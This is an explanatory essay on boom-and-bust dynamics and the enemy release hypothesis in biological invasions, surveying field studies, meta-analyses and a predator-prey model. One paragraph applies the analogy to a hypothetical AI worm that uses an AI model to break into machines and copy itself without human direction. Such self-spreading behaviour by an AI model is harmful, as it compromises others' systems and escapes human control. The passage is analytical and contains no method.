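# Boom-bust dynamics and enemy release in biological invasions, and what they imply for self-spreading AI

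## What are boom, bust and enemy release?

A biological invasion occurs when people carry a species to a new region, where it establishes itself and spreads. One of the best-known examples is Canadian waterweed, *Elodea canadensis*, a trailing green water plant from North America. *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (Elton, 1958) describes its spread in Britain, where people first noticed it in 1842, in a pond on the Scottish Border. In the same decade it turned up in Leicestershire, where it had arrived by accident on American timber, and it went on to fill rivers, canals, ditches and ponds all over the country. In the River Trent it grew so thickly that fishermen could not work their nets. At Cambridge, bargemen needed extra horses to haul their barges through it, and one or two bathers got caught in it and drowned. It was most abundant around the 1860s, then declined everywhere.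 It was still easy to find in Elton's day, but people no longer thought of it as a plague.

Ecologists call a history like this a boom and bust: a rapid rise to a high population, then a large and sustained fall. The term doesn't imply a particular cause, and the cause of the waterweed's decline is still unsettled. Elton was certain that people had not brought the plant under control, but could only guess that it had changed genetically or exhausted some scarce nutrient. Simpson and Duenas (2011), in *GB Non-native Organism Risk Assessment for Elodea canadensis*, suggested disease or a loss of nutrients. Simberloff and Ricciardi, the ecologists who annotated the 2020 edition of Elton's book, still call the collapse mysterious. Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues (2017), in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, point out that the favourite explanation for invaders in general is that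 a species does well because it has left its enemies behind, then declines when enemies build up against it again.

### The terms

A non-native species is one that lives outside its natural range because people moved it there, on purpose or by accident. Its native range is the region where it evolved, and its introduced range is the region to which people brought it. An invasive species, or invader, is a non-native species that establishes itself, spreads and does damage. Simberloff (2010), in the textbook chapter *Invasive species*, leaves out damage and requires only that the species arrive in a habitat it had not occupied before, found a population and spread without further help. On either definition, only some of the species that people move become invasive. Many imported garden plants survive only where somebody tends them. Half of the freshwater fish, mammal and bird species that people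 have taken between Europe and North America established populations, and more than half of those became invasive.

Residence time is the time since people introduced a species to a region. People often miss the arrival, so the first record gives only a minimum. According to the Flora of Northern Ireland's *Elodea canadensis* page, the first report of the waterweed in Europe came from Waringstown, County Down, in 1836. That is six years before the record from the Scottish pond, and it means the plant's residence time in the British Isles was about thirty years when the plant peaked.

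Natural enemies are the predators, herbivores, parasites and pathogens that harm a species. People who move a species rarely move all its enemies with it. Elton's example was the Australian eucalyptus. Californians grew it from seed, and none of the Australian insects that feed on it came along. In South Africa and New Zealand, several of these insect species arrived on young trees and became pests.

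Enemy release is the hypothesis that invaders thrive because they left natural enemies behind. In a species' native range, enemies kill some of its members and reduce the growth and reproduction of the survivors. In the introduced range these losses shrink, while nearby native species still suffer from their own enemies. More of the newcomer's young survive, and its population can grow faster than it would at home. Over generations, selection may also favour individuals that devote fewer resources to defence and more to growth and reproduction, an idea ecologists call the evolution of increased competitive ability.

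The wording of the enemy release hypothesis has changed, which affects what would count as evidence for it. A 2012 definition referred to the "absence" of enemies. Heger, Jeschke and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Description*, replaced this with "reduced pressure by enemies", because invaders are rarely free of enemies altogether. They define pressure as a combination of how many enemy species attack the invader, how many individuals of those species there are, and how much harm each one does. An invader with many enemy species could therefore still experience release if none of them harms it much. "Reduced" also requires a comparison. Some researchers compare the invader with populations of the same species in its native range, and others with the native species around it in the introduced range. The same invader can show release on one comparison but not the other.

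Enemy accumulation is the build-up of enemies that attack an invader in its introduced range. Enemies from the native range may arrive later, as the eucalyptus insects did in South Africa. People may also release them to suppress a pest, a practice called biological control. Species already living in the introduced range may become better at eating or infecting the invader.

Strayer and colleagues add a special case, over-invasion, in which a later invader displaces an earlier one. This seems to happen to the waterweed in Britain, where Simpson and Duenas report that two similar invaders, Nuttall's waterweed and curly waterweed, frequently displace it. Such a rival neither eats nor infects the earlier invader, so it is an enemy only in a loose sense, and the water still contains an invader afterwards.

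### The shape of a boom and bust

Strayer and colleagues divide a solitary boom and bust into four phases. The pre-boom phase covers the time before the invasion and often a lag when the species is present but scarce. This lag can last for generations. Brazilian pepper grew in Florida as isolated trees from the middle of the nineteenth century and began to spread rapidly only in about 1940, which Simberloff attributes to drainage, flood control and a falling water table. The population increases rapidly in the boom phase and decreases rapidly in the bust phase. In the post-bust phase it either persists below its peak, not necessarily at a constant level, or disappears. The British waterweed had evidently reached this last phase by the time Elton found it in "moderate and permanent occupation of many waters".

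Strayer and colleagues decline to set a threshold for how far or how fast a population must fall before the fall counts as a bust. No single rate of decline could suit both a forest tree and a tiny animal with several generations a year, and a fall of 20 per cent may matter a great deal in one place and hardly at all in another. They ask each researcher to state a measure of decline that fits the species and the question. They also ask for an area chosen in the same way, because populations on a patch of a few square metres probably boom and crash all the time, and few managers would care.

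A boom and bust is solitary if it happens once and the population does not recover. It is recurring if the rise and fall repeat, at fairly regular intervals or irregularly, and sometimes with smaller swings each time. Economists usually mean the recurring kind by "boom and bust", whereas invasion ecologists have mostly been interested in the solitary kind. Strayer and colleagues suspect this is because a solitary bust encouragingly implies that a place can recover on its own. The difference matters a lot to land managers, because a pest stays scarce after a solitary bust but returns after a bust in a recurring series. The two look alike in the early years, and someone with a short series of counts may mistake one swing of a fluctuating population for a boom and bust.

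A boom or bust can be in population size, range or impact, meaning the effect on other species and on people. These do not have to change together. The waterweed is far less abundant than it was in the 1860s, yet Simpson and Duenas report that people have recorded it in a total of 2,872 ten-kilometre map squares, so it has had a bust in numbers but has a very wide range.

An invader's impact can also change independently of its numbers. Zebra mussels, small freshwater mussels from the Old World, invaded the Hudson River in New York and reduced its zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in the water. Strayer and colleagues compared the density of mussels with their effect on zooplankton from 1993 to 2013. The effect went through a boom and bust but had practically no correlation with the number of mussels (r² below 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match), probably because the mussels' body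 sizes changed. Impacts may also lag behind the population or outlast it, so a decline in the invader and a decline in the damage each need their own evidence.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that introduced species thrive because they lack enemies is more than a century old. Heger and colleagues trace it to the Swiss botanist Albert Thellung, who wrote in 1915 that newly introduced plants usually spread because the new area lacks the competitors that would hold them in check, and often lacks certain enemies as well.

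Elton made it part of a general account of invasions. His book, which grew out of three BBC radio talks he gave in 1957, begins with what he called ecological explosions, enormous increases in the numbers of some living thing. He chose the word because an explosion releases something that other forces had been holding back. He added that these explosions may develop slowly and may die down slowly. Later in the book he called the restraining forces ecological resistance. He and other ecologists had already found about 2,500 species of animals in Wytham Woods, less than two square miles of ordinary English countryside near Oxford. A newcomer to such a place would find its food and breeding sites taken and plenty of creatures ready to kill it. He gave the waterweed as a case in which natural forces had eventually produced a balance of sorts without human help. Few ecologists cited the book before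 the early 1990s, but Simberloff and Ricciardi describe it as the most cited source in invasion biology.

Mark Williamson's *Biological Invasions* (1996) covered the bust more fully, discussing population collapses in more than 30 non-native species, according to a count by Aagaard and Lockwood (2016). Most of its boom-and-bust examples came from islands. Williamson thought the pattern "not common", but other ecologists have disputed this.

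In 2002, Ryan Keane and Michael Crawley gave the enemy release hypothesis the form that most researchers now cite. They proposed that a plant introduced to a new region should be less controlled by herbivores and other natural enemies, and should therefore become more widespread and abundant. Researchers can test this by checking whether enemies limit the plant more in its native range than in its introduced range. They have since applied the same reasoning to animals. The hypothesis also provides the theory behind biological control, since if an invader succeeds because its enemies are missing, introducing those enemies might undo that success. The 2026 review *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* still describes the hypothesis as one of the most influential ideas in the field.

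### The reassuring inference

Many people take boom and bust as reassurance that an invader will do harm for a while and then become harmless as the balance of nature returns. If invasions often go this way, the best policy may be to leave the invader alone, or at most to reduce its worst effects during the boom. Simberloff and Gibbons (2004) call this the "do-nothing approach to management" in *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, a review of population crashes among introduced species.

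The belief seems to be common outside science. Strayer and colleagues cite a Dutch survey, published by Laura Verbrugge and co-workers in 2013, in which an overwhelming majority of respondents believed that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion. They find versions of the idea in popular books, including Emma Marris's *Rambunctious Garden*, Ken Thompson's *Where Do Camels Belong?* and Fred Pearce's *The New Wild*. Pearce writes that introduced species mostly die out swiftly or "settle down and become model eco-citizens". A 2016 newspaper article on Great Lakes salmon attributed to experts the view that any introduced species tends to boom, decline and then level off.

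When enemies are the supposed cause, the inference holds only if enemies build up without anyone's help, their build-up reduces the invader's population soon enough to matter, and the damage then fades along with that population.

People can apply the same reasoning to self-spreading AI. An AI worm is a program that uses an AI model to break into machines and copy itself onto them without human direction. It might spread quickly at first because few defenders would know how to recognise or stop it. If the analogy holds, security teams and defensive AI (AI systems that find and fix weaknesses, detect intrusions or remove hostile software) would then build up against the worm, as enemies do against an invading species, and the number of copies would fall.

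## Do invaders really leave their enemies behind?

The enemy release hypothesis combines three claims: invaders lose enemy species when people move them, they suffer less harm as a result, and this is why they thrive. Each claim could be true without the next. A plant may leave behind twenty insect species that hardly ever damaged it, or it may escape serious damage but spread for another reason, such as ploughed soil. There is good evidence that most invaders lose enemy species and mixed evidence that they suffer less harm, but only a few experiments show that suffering less harm makes them successful.

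### Do they lose enemy species?

The best-known figures on enemy release come from two studies published in *Nature* in 2003. In one, Charles Mitchell and Alison Power studied 473 plant species that people had carried from Europe to the United States, and compared the fungi and viruses that attack them in each place. Torchin and Mitchell (2004) summarise the results in their review *Parasites, pathogens, and invasions by plants and animals*. The plants had escaped over 90 per cent of their fungal and viral pathogens and picked up only 13 per cent as many new ones. The loss varied with the kind of plant and pathogen. The 401 non-crop species had about three species each of rust, smut and powdery mildew fungi in Europe, and 90 per cent fewer in the United States. The 72 crops had about six each, and 64 per cent fewer in the United States. The net fall in viruses was only 24 per cent, perhaps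 because the fungi tend to be more specialised in the plants they infect.

Mark Torchin and colleagues made the same comparison for the parasites of 26 animal species, from molluscs and crustaceans to birds and mammals. The average species had 16 parasite species in its native range, mainly worms, and only three of these came with it to the introduced range. It acquired about one new parasite species there for every four it had lost, so it ended up with less than half the original number.

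Introduced species can be expected to lose parasites for several reasons. People often move only a few individuals, which may not carry the rarer parasites. Zebra mussels can travel as drifting larvae, which don't carry the adults' parasites. Many parasites need two or more host species to complete their life cycle, and can't establish themselves if one is missing. Others die out unless their hosts live close together, and newly arrived hosts rarely do. Black rats kept 38 per cent of their native parasites, about twice the average, and Torchin and Mitchell suggest this is because people introduced them repeatedly.

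The raw counts may overstate the loss. In *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004) point out that biologists have often studied a species more thoroughly in its native range. Of 26 randomly selected studies on the parasites of rats, mosquitofish and rabbits, only five dealt with the introduced range. A list for the whole native range also includes enemies that never lived where the founders came from, so the founders could not have left them behind. Mitchell and Power partly answered this objection by adjusting for the size of each plant's range, and still found fewer pathogens in America.

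Species lists can also miss a partial loss of enemies. A smut fungus that infects the flowers of bladder campion lives in both the plant's native and introduced ranges, so a list shows no change. But the fungus was present in 36 per cent of the native populations and only 8 per cent of the introduced ones.

A few invaders don't fit this pattern. Horseweed, *Conyza canadensis*, had richer communities of disease-causing fungi outside its native range than within it, according to the Journal of Ecology Blog's *A global invasion and divergence in plant-pathogen interactions* (2026). In the non-native range, plants with more of these fungi in the soil around their roots, relative to the roots themselves, were larger.

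### Do they suffer less harm?

Torchin and Mitchell express release as the difference in enemy pressure between the two ranges:

R = Σ(M × V) in the native range − Σ(M × V) in the introduced range

R is the amount of release, M is the average abundance of an enemy species, and V is its virulence, the harm it does. Σ adds up M × V over every enemy species in that range. An invader may therefore gain almost nothing from losing most of its enemy species, or a great deal from losing one. As of 2004, nobody had measured every term for any species. Researchers usually measure something simpler, such as how many insects live on a plant or how much of its leaves they eat.

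The main early synthesis for plants and insects was Liu and Stiling's 2006 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier studies. Plants had many more species of plant-eating insect in their native range than in their introduced range, and the missing insects were disproportionately specialists, which feed on only one or a few kinds of plant. Insects also damaged native plants more than they damaged invasive plants of the same genus. But plants suffered only marginally more damage in their native range than in their introduced range, and few studies had made that comparison.

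Meijer and colleagues (2016) worried that earlier work covered few plant species and mixed anecdotal observations with years of field data, so for *A review and meta-analysis of the enemy release hypothesis* they assembled 68 datasets covering more than 700 plant species. Native plants had significantly more insect species than the non-native plants around them, but the number of individual insects and the amount of damage did not differ significantly. Plants of the same species had significantly more individual insects in their native range than in their non-native range. All four studies that compared damage between the two ranges found more in the native range, but Meijer and colleagues could not pool them because each covered only one plant species.

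The answer depends on whether researchers compare an invader with its own species in the native range or with its native neighbours in the introduced range. Suppose insects eat 20 per cent of a plant's leaves in its native range and 8 per cent in its introduced range, where they also eat 8 per cent of its native neighbours' leaves. The invader has escaped more than half the damage but has no advantage over its rivals. When researchers compare the two ranges, the climate, the soil and the general abundance of enemies also differ. On some oceanic islands, for example, enemies are scarce for every species. Comparing neighbours in the same place avoids this problem, but the result can depend on which native species the researcher chooses, since some kinds of plant support far more insects than others.

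The gap also has a biological explanation. Invaders mostly lose specialist enemies, while generalists in the new region can attack both invaders and natives. Colautti and colleagues add that an invader has not evolved defences against local enemies. If its population descends from a few founders, it may also have lost some of the genetic variety that helps a species resist disease. Local enemies could therefore harm it more than they harm natives. Colautti and colleagues reviewed 25 studies. Of the 12 that compared native and introduced populations of the same species, ten clearly supported release. Only four of the 13 that compared invaders with native species did so, and another four found the opposite.

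*How strong is enemy release?* (Zeng, Schembri and colleagues, 2023), the broadest synthesis, shows the same gap in 691 comparisons covering plants, animals and algae. On average, introduced species experienced 30 per cent as much enemy pressure as in their native range, and 57 per cent as much as their native relatives in the new region. In about a third of the comparisons, the introduced population faced higher pressure.

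Recent surveys of leaf damage don't agree either. Xirocostas and colleagues (2023), in *The great escape*, found about seven times more damage in the native range of 16 plant species introduced from Europe to Australia. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A global analysis of enemy release and its variation with latitude*, found that herbivores ate significantly less of introduced plants than of native ones, but only among woody species. *Global test of the enemy release hypothesis reveals similar patterns of herbivory*, a 2024 preprint, covers 788 populations of 503 species and reports no overall difference between native and non-native populations. Part of the disagreement may come from the type of comparison, since Xirocostas and colleagues compared the same species in both ranges.

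### Is this why they thrive?

Mitchell and Power's study also provided some of the best early evidence that release helps invaders succeed. Among the harmful plants in their sample, those that had escaped more of their fungi and viruses were more widely listed as damaging weeds in the United States. This is only a correlation, but at least one experiment supports the same conclusion. DeWalt and colleagues used fungicide and insecticide to protect soapbush, a tropical shrub, in its native Costa Rica and in Hawaii, where it is invasive. The treatment helped the plants only in the shade of the Costa Rican forest. This would explain why soapbush grows in open places in Costa Rica but also invades the forest understorey in Hawaii.

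Colautti and colleagues doubted that such cases could support a general rule, because practically every introduced species, even a harmless one, loses some enemies. That loss cannot explain on its own why a few species become invasive. A proper test has to include introduced species that did not spread, and they found no such study in 2004. Later studies have made this comparison, and their results mostly go against the hypothesis. *Non-native, non-naturalised plants suffer less herbivory* reports leaf surveys in Europe in which introduced plants that had not established wild populations were eaten less than native plants. Release therefore does not seem to have been enough to make them invaders. Schultheis and co-workers (2015) found that release was not associated with invasiveness. In a 2014 experiment by Dawson and co-workers, described on the website Invasive Plants Western USA, pesticide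 increased growth about equally in invasive, non-invasive and native species.

Losing enemies can help a species only if those enemies limited it at home. Prior, Powell and colleagues (2014), in *Insights from community ecology into the role of enemy release*, argue that most research overlooks this condition. They pooled 170 studies in which ecologists had removed natural enemies from species in their native range. On a scale where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one, removing enemies had an effect of 0.38 on land plants, 1.17 on freshwater plants, and at least 0.90 on marine plants and animals. Nearly all the experiments that compare enemy effects in both ranges concern land plants, so ecologists have mostly tested enemy release on the group with the least to gain from it. Strong effects at home do not guarantee release, though, because many plant-eaters in water are generalists,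 and an aquatic plant may find similar ones wherever it goes.

Individual cases show how the condition can fail. Common ragweed lost many of its enemies when it reached Europe, but removing its enemies in its native range had made little difference compared with disturbing the soil. The gall wasp *Neuroterus saltatorius* was more abundant in its introduced range, where parasitoids (insects whose larvae grow in or on other insects and kill them) attacked it less, a pattern consistent with enemy release. But when Prior and Jessica Hellmann reduced parasitoid attack in both ranges, more of the wasps still survived in the introduced range, so something other than parasitoids, possibly better host plants, accounted for most of the difference.

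Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, found 106 tests of enemy release, of which 54 per cent supported it. Across six leading hypotheses about invasions, support was significantly lower in the more recent half of the studies than in the earlier half. For enemy release it fell by about 10 percentage points, which they call slight. Such declines may occur because journals prefer positive results while an idea is new, or because researchers begin with the species in which they expect the strongest effect. What the 106 tests measured matters more here than the decline. Seventy-five compared enemy attack or damage on the invader with that on the same species at home or on native species. Only 22 asked whether a species benefited from the absence of enemies, and nine compared invasive with non-invasive introduced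 species. The 54 per cent therefore mainly measures support for the claim that invaders are attacked less, rather than the claim that this helps them succeed.

Zeng and colleagues' larger compilation includes measures of the invader's own fitness, which showed no significant release on average. Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025), in *When the novelty wears off*, conclude that there is more evidence against the hypothesis than for it, although it holds for some species. They suggest that many invasive plants have plenty of generalist enemies and succeed because they grow fast enough to replace what they lose. The enemies that multiply on the invader then spread to slower-growing native plants and harm them more.

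In a simple mathematical model, an invading plant can suppress a native one through a shared enemy even if the two plants don't compete at all. Without enemies, they coexist. With a shared enemy, the native population persists until the invader arrives, then falls steeply because the invader supports a much larger enemy population. Invaders can also benefit from enemies they bring with them. American crayfish carried a fungal parasite to Europe that wiped out most of the native crayfish populations.

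### Do released plants evolve to grow instead of defend themselves?

Some species keep their enemies in check at home, but only with defences such as tannins or tough leaves, which use resources that could go to growth. Losing those enemies brings these species no immediate benefit, but their descendants could evolve to put less into defence and more into growth. Bernd Blossey and Rolf Nötzold proposed this shift in 1995 as the evolution of increased competitive ability. Enemy release could therefore also benefit species that their enemies did not limit at home, though the benefit would take longer to appear.

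Researchers test the idea by growing plants from the native and introduced ranges side by side in a common garden, so that any consistent differences between them are probably inherited. *Contrasting effects of specialist and generalist herbivores on resistance evolution* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2018) pooled 61 such studies of 32 invasive species. Specialist herbivores did about 29 per cent more damage to introduced-range plants than to native-range plants, and the introduced plants contained about 23 per cent less of the substances, such as tannins, that make leaves hard to digest. Both findings fit the idea. But generalists did about 28 per cent less damage to the introduced plants, which had apparently become better defended against the enemies they still faced. Levels of toxins and of physical defences such as hairs did not differ significantly.

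These results fit the shifting defence hypothesis, a modified version of the idea, better than the original. Selection seems to change the kind of defence a plant has, and it may not free many resources for growth. An earlier meta-analysis by Felker-Quinn and colleagues (2013) found that invasive plants evolve, but it found little support for increased competitive ability and no change in resistance. Zhang and colleagues point out that the earlier study judged resistance only by how well the herbivores did, and their own analysis also found no difference on that measure. In 2025, Dickie and colleagues still described the evidence for increased competitive ability as mixed.

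### How much does enemy release explain?

Nobody has calculated what share of invasions enemy release causes, and the few studies that measure its contribution have found very different effects. In a Canadian grassland, soil fungi severely reduced the growth of rare native plants but had little effect on five highly invasive ones. Plants' responses to soil organisms in pots explained more than half of the variation in how common the species were in the field. Escape from specialist enemies contributed little to the success of houndstongue, however. Williams and co-workers manipulated both these enemies and soil disturbance in the plant's native and introduced ranges, and used the results to model population growth. The plant did better in the introduced range mainly because other plants there were slower to colonise disturbed ground.

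It is also hard to predict which species will benefit from enemy release. *In poor taste* (Xirocostas, Slavich and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leaf traits that affect how palatable a plant is and found that none correlated with how much release the plant experienced above ground. Enemy release is also only one of many proposed explanations for invasions. *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* covers 39 hypotheses, 34 of which concern why non-native species succeed.

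On this evidence, enemy release is a substantial cause of some invasions and a minor cause of others, but not a general explanation of why species become invasive. A new invader has probably lost some enemies, but showing that it thrives for that reason requires separate evidence, ideally from an experiment that removes enemies in both its native and invaded ranges. If enemies never limited the species at home, there is less reason to expect it to decline when the same enemies reach its new range.

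## How do enemies build up, and how long does it take?

An invader's advantage from losing its enemies may be temporary, because enemies can build up again in the introduced range. Ecologists have tried to measure how long this takes by comparing species that arrived at different times. Some found that release fades after about 50 years, some found that harm from soil organisms grows over centuries, and others found no effect of time.

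### How enemies reach an invader

In the simplest case, an invader's old enemies arrive later, as the Australian eucalyptus insects did in South Africa. Dickie and colleagues suggest that this is most common when the invader comes from a nearby or well-connected region, or when traders often move it. These enemies are already adapted to the invader, so they can harm it once their own populations have grown. The delay depends mostly on when someone happens to bring them over, which may be soon after the invader arrives or never.

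Local enemies can also switch to the newcomer. Xirocostas and colleagues (2023) cite a case from the Iberian peninsula in which plant-eating insects began eating silver wattle, an Australian tree, and an ice plant from South Africa. Some animals learn to use a new food within their own lifetimes. Plant-eating fish in the Mediterranean have learned to eat an invasive seaweed, *Caulerpa cylindracea*, according to Sheppard, Brian and colleagues (2026) in *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions*. Switching is probably easier when the invader has close relatives among the native species. Kotanen (2009) points out in *Escape of invasive plants from herbivory* that enemies adapted to those relatives may also be able to attack the invader.

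Invading plant-eating insects also acquire more native enemies the longer they have been in a region, and most of these enemies are generalists, according to evidence cited in *Traits across trophic levels interact to influence parasitoid establishment in biological control*.

Evolution can then make local enemies more effective. At one site in the United States, the butterfly *Euphydryas editha* used to prefer laying its eggs on a native plant but now prefers ribwort plantain, a European species that had been there for more than 20 years. *Rapid adaptation of insect herbivores to an invasive plant* describes a similar change in insects that feed on the Chinese tallow tree, which has invaded North America. Researchers ran feeding tests and planted gardens in places that the tree had reached at different times. Insects ate most, and the trees did worst, where the tree had been present longest.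 These places may also differ in climate and soil, so time may not be the whole explanation.

Garlic mustard, a European herb that has invaded North American woods, shows how hard it can be to attribute such a change to enemies alone. *Linkages of plant–soil feedbacks and underlying invasion mechanisms* suggests that soil microbes may evolve the ability to break down the toxins the plant releases, and cites a finding that native communities become more resistant to the plant as the invasion ages. But garlic mustard also produces less toxin in populations more than 50 years old. Sheppard and colleagues attribute this to competition among garlic mustard plants, which favours individuals that produce less of a toxin useful mainly against other species. Either change would make the plant less harmful over time, but only the change in the microbes involves an enemy.

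Native competitors and prey can adapt as well. In the United States, the native grass *Vulpia microstachys* has evolved to compete better for the resources that an invading brome grass uses. An earlier meta-analysis that Sheppard and colleagues cite found that native plants with experience of an invader generally performed better than those without it. Better competitors and warier prey leave an invader less space or food, and a researcher who counts only the invader may be unable to tell their effect from that of enemies.

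### Why enemies lag behind, and how invaders respond

Sheppard and colleagues built a mathematical model to show how resistance might change during an invasion. It is a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe predators and their prey. With one kind of invader and one kind of enemy, it reduces to two equations:

Change in I = r × I × (1 − I/K) − a × I × N

Change in N = c × a × I × N − m × N

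Here I is the density of the invader and N the density of its enemy. The invader grows at rate r when rare, and K is the highest invader density the habitat can support. Each enemy attacks at rate a, turns what it eats into new enemies with efficiency c, and dies at rate m.

In the second equation, the enemy can increase only when I is greater than m/(c × a). Until the invader is that common, local enemies die faster than they can breed on it, so their buildup is delayed even if they are present from the first day. If evolution doubles the rate of attack, the enemy needs only half as many invaders to increase.

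The full model has 30 types of invader, which grow at different rates, and 30 types of enemy, which attack at different rates. The invaders rise almost to their maximum density while the enemies are still scarce, and during this rise selection strongly favours the fastest-growing invaders. The more effective enemies then become common, the invaders decline, and both settle at an equilibrium. The model's time units are arbitrary, so it gives a plausible order of events but not how long they take. Sheppard and colleagues also caution that the details depend on the values they chose.

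Real invaders evolve in response to enemies. In Europe, invasive populations of Himalayan balsam up to 85 years old show greater resistance to plant-eaters, apparently because native plant-eaters attacked them more over time. But *Effect of residence time on trait evolution in invasive plants* (2024), a meta-analysis, found no consistent direction of change in most of the traits that help plants invade. Growth was the exception. Theory had predicted that it would decline in older populations as enemies returned, but plants in older populations grew larger. An invader's dominance may therefore last longer than the build-up of enemies alone would suggest.

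### Comparing old arrivals with recent ones

Few researchers have followed a single invader and its enemies for a century. Most compare species, or populations of one species, that were introduced at different times. The most influential comparison is *Are invaders moving targets?* (Hawkes 2007), a meta-analysis of published data on plants. Release was strongest in species introduced less than 50 years earlier and weaker in those introduced 50 to 200 years earlier. Plant-eaters damaged the second group about as much as they damaged the same species in their native ranges. Dickie and colleagues take this to mean that release may last as little as 50 years.

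Hawkes found that introduced plants' initial release from both plant-eaters and pathogens disappeared over time. But pathogen attack varied widely when Hawkes compared the same species in its native and introduced ranges. Compared with native relatives, introduced plants had less damage from pathogens but no less from plant-eaters.

Hawkes also grew native and introduced species of *Senecio*, the genus that includes ragworts, side by side in a garden in Britain. Aphids and pathogens attacked the introduced species less. Species that had been in Britain for more than 300 years differed from recent arrivals mainly in that their degree of release varied more from year to year, so the experiment didn't show a simple loss of release with time.

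Plants change the organisms in the soil around them, and ecologists call the effect on later plants of the same species plant–soil feedback. To measure it, they typically compare how a species grows in soil it has already occupied with how it grows in sterile soil. Poorer growth in the occupied soil suggests that harmful organisms have built up there. In *Negative soil feedbacks accumulate over time for non-native plant species*, Diez, Dickie and colleagues (2010) found that this harmful effect was stronger in species that had become established in New Zealand longer ago. It was also stronger in more widespread species and weaker in species that were more abundant locally. Sheppard and colleagues describe the harm as appearing 100 to 300 years after invasion. Diez and colleagues conclude that species accumulate enemies as they spread, and that these enemies can limit how dense a species becomes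 in any one place.

In the Netherlands, too, introduced plants tend to be less dominant the longer they have been present. *Local dominance of exotic plants declines with residence time* reports an experiment testing whether soil organisms were responsible, which found no evidence that they were. The Dutch pattern looks like a bust and the New Zealand result looks like a cause of one, but neither study demonstrates both.

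The broadest recent evidence is a meta-analysis by Sheppard and colleagues, who pooled 240 experiments on how much native species hold back introduced plants. For 1,079 measurements, they knew the time since introduction, which ranged from 6 to 523 years. Native resistance weakened for about the first 200 years, then strengthened again. This curve fits the data only slightly better than a straight line (p = 0.048), and the term that makes it bend is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Different trends in different habitats could also have produced the curve. Resistance here includes competition as well as damage by enemies. Competition had the strongest effect. Above-ground plant-eaters and diseases also held introduced plants back, but soil organisms had no consistent effect.

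This result doesn't fit easily with Hawkes's finding that enemies had largely caught up within 50 to 200 years, because Sheppard and colleagues found that resistance was still weakening over that period. The two analyses measure different things, since an invader may suffer as much damage as it did at home while becoming better at competing with its neighbours. Still, they give little basis for setting a precise date when an invader's advantage ends.

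### Pests on introduced crops

Older work on crops suggests that time may matter less than area. Strong, McCoy and Rey (1977), in *Time and the Number of Herbivore Species*, argued against the idea that a plant simply keeps acquiring insect species the longer it has been in a region. Earlier studies had found that the size of a plant's range was the main influence on how many species attack it, but had only crude estimates of how long each plant had been present. Sugarcane suited the 1977 test because people have planted it in many parts of the world and have often recorded when. The paper covers sugarcane's insects and other arthropod pests in 51 regions, with dates of introduction and areas in cultivation.

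Strong and colleagues concluded that the number of species on a plant rises to a ceiling. The ceiling is higher for a crop that covers a large area, because more insects can find the crop and it can support more of them. Other ecologists later criticised the quality of the data. If Strong and colleagues were right, enemies build up early, and after that the number of species changes mainly when the invader spreads further. That would fit the finding in New Zealand that harmful soil effects were stronger in widespread plants.

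Counting pest species also misses one kind of change, since an insect that evolves to do more damage still counts as one species.

### Studies that found no effect of time

In 2005, Carpenter and Cappuccino found that time since introduction did not affect how much plant-eaters damaged 35 introduced plant species. Xirocostas and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more demanding design, comparing each species at several sites across its native and introduced ranges.

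Zoe Xirocostas and her colleagues measured leaf damage on 16 herbaceous plant species at five sites in Europe, from Madrid to Tartu in Estonia, and seven in Australia, from Brisbane to Hobart. Xirocostas made 11,600 estimates by eye of how much of a leaf animals had eaten or damaged, and computer measurements of a sample of the leaves agreed to within one per cent. Every species tended to suffer more damage in Europe, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. Overall, damage was 6.55 times as high in Europe as in Australia, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 14.

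If enemies build up steadily, this ratio should be smaller for plants that reached Australia earlier. Xirocostas and colleagues found no significant link between the ratio and arrival time (p = 0.13), or between the ratio and the area the plant occupied in Australia, the climate or the altitude. Like many other studies, theirs found that plants introduced earlier now occupied larger areas, so their sample was large enough to detect at least one effect of time.

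### Why the results may differ

The choice of species explains part of the disagreement. The plants in the Australian study had been there for roughly 120 to 220 years, so the study could not have detected a change in the first 50 years, when Hawkes found the strongest release. If enemies build up quickly and then level off, as Strong and colleagues argued, plants already past that stage should show little further change.

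This cannot be the whole answer. On Hawkes's figures, plants that had been in Australia for more than a century should suffer about as much damage there as in Europe, but they suffered less than a sixth as much. One possible reason is that the specialist enemies of European plants have further to travel to Australia than to many other places. Another is that Xirocostas and colleagues chose plants that are widespread in south-eastern Australia and that people are not controlling with released enemies, and both criteria may have favoured plants that had kept their advantage. They also suggest that a recent arrival in disturbed land full of other introduced species may meet suitable enemies sooner than an older arrival in a stable habitat.

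Nearly all the studies also measure species at one point in time and infer change from differences between species that arrived at different dates. But people may have imported different kinds of plants in the nineteenth century than they did later. If the earlier imports were weaker competitors, they would do worse today even if no enemies had built up. Dates of arrival are uncertain, too. Xirocostas and colleagues used the earliest record for the whole continent, which ignores later introductions to other regions. And since Hawkes found that release varied more from year to year in the older *Senecio* species, measurements from a single season may miss a trend or suggest a false one.

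The third problem is that damage does not necessarily reduce a plant's population, because a fast-growing plant can replace what it loses. Yellow starthistle, a Eurasian weed, may be an example of this with damage from the soil. *Range-Expanding Populations of a Globally Introduced Weed Experience Negative Plant-Soil Feedbacks* found harmful soil effects only in Argentina and California, where the weed was spreading fastest. Perhaps these effects are too weak to matter, or they might even speed up the spread, because the plants do better in fresh ground just outside an established stand than within it.

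Only eight of the 240 experiments that Sheppard and colleagues analysed measured population growth, and the estimate for above-ground plant-eaters and diseases was too uncertain to show whether they reduced it. The typical experiment lasted 28 weeks. For invaders in general, evidence on how their effect on other species changes over time is also thin. Iacarella (2015) knew of only two studies that had compared the effect per individual invader between places invaded at different times.

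### The timescale in years and generations

For plants, the evidence suggests that local enemies can begin to respond within a few decades, and that a substantial build-up takes 50 to 300 years where it happens at all. The 50-year figure comes mainly from Hawkes's meta-analysis, and the 300-year figure from the soils of New Zealand. In the Australian study, some plants still had a large advantage after 120 years or more. There is much less evidence of this kind for animals. All these figures are based on damage or growth, so they don't estimate when an invader's population will fall.

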